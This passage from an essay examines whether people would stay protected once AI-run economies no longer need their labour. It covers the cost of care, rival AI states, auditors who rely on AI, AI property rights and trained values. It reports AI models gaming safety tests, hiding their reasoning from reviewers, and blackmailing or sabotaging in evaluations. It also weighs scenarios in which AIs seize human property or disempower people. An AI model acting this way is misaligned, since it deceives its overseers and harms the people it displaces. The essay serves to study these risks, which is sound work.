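Mowshowitz replies that the argument never assumed collusion, and the Highland Clearances support him. Landlords did not need to conspire against their tenants, because each landlord could get a higher rent from a sheep farmer. Division among AIs would protect people from a joint attack, but not from many AIs separately deciding that land would be worth more without the people on it.

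*How to Count AIs* (2026), which proposes placing AI agents inside companies with human owners, gives a more practical answer. People would still be able to vote and to regulate AI. They could also tax it heavily, since AIs may have no clear sense of leisure and so might not work less when taxed. These protections hold as long as elections decide what the police and the tax office do, but a ruler can close an elected parliament, as the emir of Kuwait did.

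### What it would cost to keep people

Even a ruler who gets nothing from people might look after them if doing so is cheap enough. Suppose an economy produces 100, and feeding, housing and treating everyone costs 30. If AI raises output to 10,000 and care still costs 30, its share of output falls from 30 percent to 0.3 percent.

Protecting everyone might be easier for a very rich AI-run system than protecting Rome's Jews was for the popes. If so, a weak belief in looking after people might be enough to protect them.

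But the bookkeeping condition also includes A, what the same resources would earn in another use. When people yield nothing, V is zero, and protection continues only while

S + B > K + A

so penalties and belief together must outweigh both the cost of care and the value of the land and energy people use. Suppose these would be worth 20 to someone else at the start. What happens next depends on whether their value grows with the economy:

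| | Output 100 | Output 10,000, A unchanged | Output 10,000, A grows with output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of care (K) | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Value of land and energy elsewhere (A) | 20 | 20 | 2,000 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 2,030 |
| Share of output | 50% | 0.5% | 20.3% |

In the last column, supporting people is still a smaller burden than it was at the start, but weak goodwill is unlikely to be enough to keep a fifth of economic output going to them.

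Duvenaud expects something like the middle column first. He thinks goods and services will become very cheap, people will live in luxury, and nobody will have much reason to displace them. After the machine economy has doubled enough times, land or energy will become scarce. A government that could use a family's acre to run millions of digital minds might then see the family as selfish for keeping it. He admits that this is one of the less certain parts of his argument and that people might keep collecting a small income forever.

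*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) also warns that human and AI economies sharing a finite planet could come into conflict over energy, land or minerals. It notes one exception, an AI economy that operates entirely in space. That would keep A low, because the machines would have no use for the land people live on.

A ruler could also lower A by moving people. In the last column, if everyone moved to places whose land and energy were worth only 50 to anyone else, the total would fall from 2,030 to 80, or 0.8 percent of output. The Sutherland estate moved its tenants to the coast, and Australia proposed moving the Nauruans. A ruler may therefore have enough goodwill to feed people but not enough to let them stay where they are. The low cost of care also does little to restrain a ruler who fears or despises people. Kuwait stripped people of citizenship even though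 it may have saved very little by doing so.

### Rival AI-run states and places to go

Rulers competed for Russian peasants and Kuwaiti pearl merchants because these people produced something. An AI-run state would gain little by attracting a rival's citizens, who would only add to its costs, though it might still want the rival's land and energy.

Competition could also put states that looked after their people at a disadvantage. If care and land took 20.3 percent of output, a state that abandoned its people would have about 25 percent more to spend on weapons and growth than an otherwise identical state that supported them. If they took 0.5 percent, the advantage would hardly matter. The effect of competition depends heavily on how scarce land and energy become. Kulveit and colleagues add that states which rely on people for defense or economic decisions may fall behind those that give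 AI more power, so even a government that wants to keep people in charge may find it hard to do so.

Cowen's checks and balances could still help if some of the rivals cared about people. Germany was a demanding critic of other colonial powers at the League of Nations after losing its own colonies, and one AI-run state might expose another's abuses for equally selfish reasons. But rivalry does not make the rivals care about people. Mowshowitz points out that checks and balances among humans do not protect monkeys, which survive because many people want them to.

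People could leave only if they had somewhere to go. Poland and the Ottoman Empire took in Jews partly because the newcomers were useful, and people whose work nobody needs cannot count on a similar welcome. They might go to a country that people still ran, if one could withstand its AI-run rivals. Otherwise they might live off their own land, outside the AI economy. Duvenaud mentions the possibility of setting Earth aside as a nature preserve where people live somewhat like the Amish. Either way, people would have to keep land that others might want, so their safety would depend more on property rights than on their freedom to leave.

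### Outside auditors who rely on AI

The United States has begun to arrange outside review of AI companies. According to Reuters, the White House said on December 3, 2026 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. The commitments are voluntary, and minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until the end of January. At first, therefore, these audits are more like the League's Mandates Commission, which could only report, than Britain's supervision of the Indian princes.

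Some companies had already allowed outside scrutiny of their AI. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems, ran a pilot assessment of AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which it describes in *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. In October, three METR researchers reviewed Anthropic's assessment of whether its models might act against human wishes when the stakes were high. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) write in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that they worked only from the company's internal report and that Anthropic could have blocked publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and the researchers did not change their conclusions.

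METR had better terms the next month for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic shared extensive private data. Anthropic could redact what was not public, but METR could say that it had done so. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. An outsider with good access could therefore disagree with the company in public, but nobody had to act on the disagreement.

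Ajeya Cotra (2026) doubts that auditors know how to do this work yet. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, she writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI might try to escape human control. A model may do well on a safety test because it learned in training to game such tests. Companies also don't make standard claims that an auditor could check.

Auditing gets harder as models improve. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. A reviewer who reads what the model writes will therefore miss more of its thinking. Lindsey's team at Anthropic is working on ways to find problems directly in a model's internal activity.

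Reviewers will probably need AI to keep up, and companies are already using it this way. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) includes Claude's review of the company's misalignment risk assessment and describes automated monitoring of how staff use its models. AI could make oversight much better in some respects. For example, an AI auditor could read every record, which the Mandates Commission never could.

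An auditor's AI might share the flaws of the system it reviews, especially if the same company built both. Using models from several developers would reduce this risk but not remove it, because developers use similar data and methods. Someone also has to enforce the findings. If AI also runs the courts and the police, people would be relying on one part of an AI-run system to restrain another.

### Property law that AIs might need too

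Legal standing might survive if AIs had their own reasons to keep the law. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein argue for giving AIs some legal rights, partly to make people safer. They start from a situation in which humans and AIs cannot trust each other. Each side does better by permanently disempowering or destroying the other, whatever the other does, even though a conflict would greatly harm both.

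A promise to treat AIs well may not be enough to prevent conflict between them and people. *Beyond Control: The Strategic Case for AI Rights*, which summarizes Salib and Goldstein's argument, explains that people might break a burdensome promise if they felt threatened, and that a small shift in the balance of power could bring conflict back. Salib and Goldstein would instead let AIs make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as companies can. People and AIs could then make many small trades, and each side would lose future profits by attacking the other.

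An invented example shows how this works and when it would fail. Suppose AIs could seize resources worth 50 from people at once, or trade with them and gain 10 a year. If the AIs value a gain next year at 90 percent of the same gain now, endless trade is worth

10 / (1 − 0.9) = 100

and they do better by keeping the peace. If people can offer only enough to yield 2 a year, trade is worth 20, and seizure pays. The proposal could help while AIs still want something from people, such as work or permission to use their land. It would do less once people had little to sell. Salib and Goldstein themselves say that these rights are "not a panacea" and identify many ways that a catastrophic conflict could still happen.

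In *The case for AI property rights*, Guive Assadi offers a reason for peace that does not depend on trade. He argues that property is secure because everyone respects it and expects others to do the same. If AIs took the property of people who no longer worked, they would weaken the rules that protect their own. *Against Coercion* (2026) similarly suggests that AIs would value shared legal rights as protection against each other. It proposes that each AI own its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and the computing resources it needs.

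The earlier cases weaken this argument, because rulers often took one group's property without making anyone else's less secure. When Edward I took over the Jews' houses and the debts owed to them, Christian landowners kept trusting their own titles. The Highland evictions and Mexico's Lerdo Law even took land from people in the name of property rights. AIs could single out human owners just as easily, perhaps more easily, since it would be hard to mistake a person for an AI.

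AIs would have a better reason to protect people if they expected to become obsolete. An older model might worry that a rule letting newer models take property from the unproductive would soon apply to it. Bishop von Galen's sermon made a similar appeal to self-interest. This would only work on AIs that cared about their own future and could not count on being updated.

People could also keep their legal rights while those rights lost most of their value. Duvenaud points to the English aristocracy, which had land and political connections before the Industrial Revolution but captured little of the new wealth. That would be a fairly comfortable decline. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* describes a worse possibility, in which sufficiently capable AI ignores human property rights and takes all physical capital. Property law can't protect people from owners strong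 enough to disregard it, unless those owners still want its protection themselves.

### Values trained before the ruler has power

The closest thing an AI has to a binding ideology is the set of values it learns in training. Subjects could rarely choose what a future king believed, but developers can try to shape an AI's values before anyone gives it power. They can also test whether it does the right thing when that requires giving something up, which is evidence that most of the historical cases lack.

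*Claude's Constitution* describes the values, character and behavior that Anthropic wants its AI model Claude to have, and helps shape Claude's training. Anthropic acknowledges in the document that Claude may not always live up to it. As with the popes' decrees, the text alone is weak evidence of how the ruler will behave.

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested which kinds of training reduce unethical behavior. They put older Claude models in fictional situations where a model could reach its goal by doing something unethical, such as blackmailing an engineer or sabotaging research. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22 percent of the tests. Training it on about 10,000 examples of an AI behaving well in similar situations reduced this only to 15 percent. When the examples also included good ethical reasons for the behavior, the rate fell to about 3 percent.

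The researchers then trained the model on quite different material, conversations in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the AI gave advice. This reduced misbehavior to about zero and used about one twenty-eighth as much training text as the best version of the direct method. The model also did better on a broader set of alignment tests. The direct method, which trained the model on situations like the original tests, had improved scores on those tests without making the model behave better in general, so a developer who used it could easily believe a model was safer than it was.

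In another experiment, they had the models read documents about the constitution and stories about AIs that behaved well, and the rate of blackmail fell from 65 to 19 percent. The benefits of this kind of reading lasted through later training that rewarded the model for its performance, which is encouraging because an AI-run system would go through a lot of such training. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found that early reading can also change what a model learns later. They gave two models identical alignment training, but the models adopted different values because they had first read different descriptions of how they should behave.

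Other results are less encouraging. In OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, researchers trained a model on documents about well-behaved or badly behaved AIs. The effects tended to disappear after the model learned to reason through problems. The choice of documents also made little difference in realistic conversations and tasks. Lindsey writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts.

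Jurkovic and colleagues agreed in October 2026 that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment in Anthropic's models had been low that July. They attributed the low risk mainly to the models' limited abilities rather than to their values or the company's safeguards. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. If they are right, people had not yet had to rely on trained values for protection from an AI capable of catastrophic harm.

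Trained values could last longer than a king's beliefs, because a developer can copy them into every version of a model and use them to train the next one. But a mistake in those values would affect every copy, so a million copies of one model might all fail people in the same way, whereas a cruel landlord had kinder landlords nearby.

Protection also depends on whom an AI's values lead it to serve. A ruler who wanted to get rid of people could order an AI that always obeys its owner to do it. Human soldiers sometimes refuse such orders, and replacing them with AI would remove that protection unless developers trained the AI to refuse too. But an AI that can refuse its owner might also do so for bad reasons, so developers have to be much surer of its values before they allow it that much independence.

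### The dispute over handing decisions to AI

In November 2026, AI leaders argued publicly about whether people should ever give up this much control. Axios reported on November 25 that some Anthropic employees think humanity will hand decision-making power to superintelligent AI (AI far more capable than any person), and that in many cases it should. Axios also cited earlier remarks by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, about turning life-critical decisions over to AI. Alexandr Wang of Meta and Sam Altman of OpenAI then argued for keeping humans in charge, without naming Anthropic.

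Anthropic responded that it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight. Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will, according to Newsweek. He said AI should stay subject to democratic processes and that letting it govern society is different from letting it complete a task, such as driving a car. Axios stood by its report.

Amodei's distinction is clear enough for a car but less so for deciding who gets a disability pension or which protesters the police should arrest. A government could hand AI thousands of such tasks without deciding to let it govern. Duvenaud expects politicians to drift into this by relying more and more on AI advisers, and thinks voters may be happier with the results at first. Absentee Highland landlords came to depend on their estate managers in much the same way.

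It may therefore be more useful to ask whether people could take back a type of decision after AI had been making it for several years. They would need officials who still knew how to do the work, and police who would obey a court rather than the AI system. People can best insist on these arrangements while governments and companies still need their work and consent, just as Norwegians were better placed than Kuwaitis when the oil money arrived.
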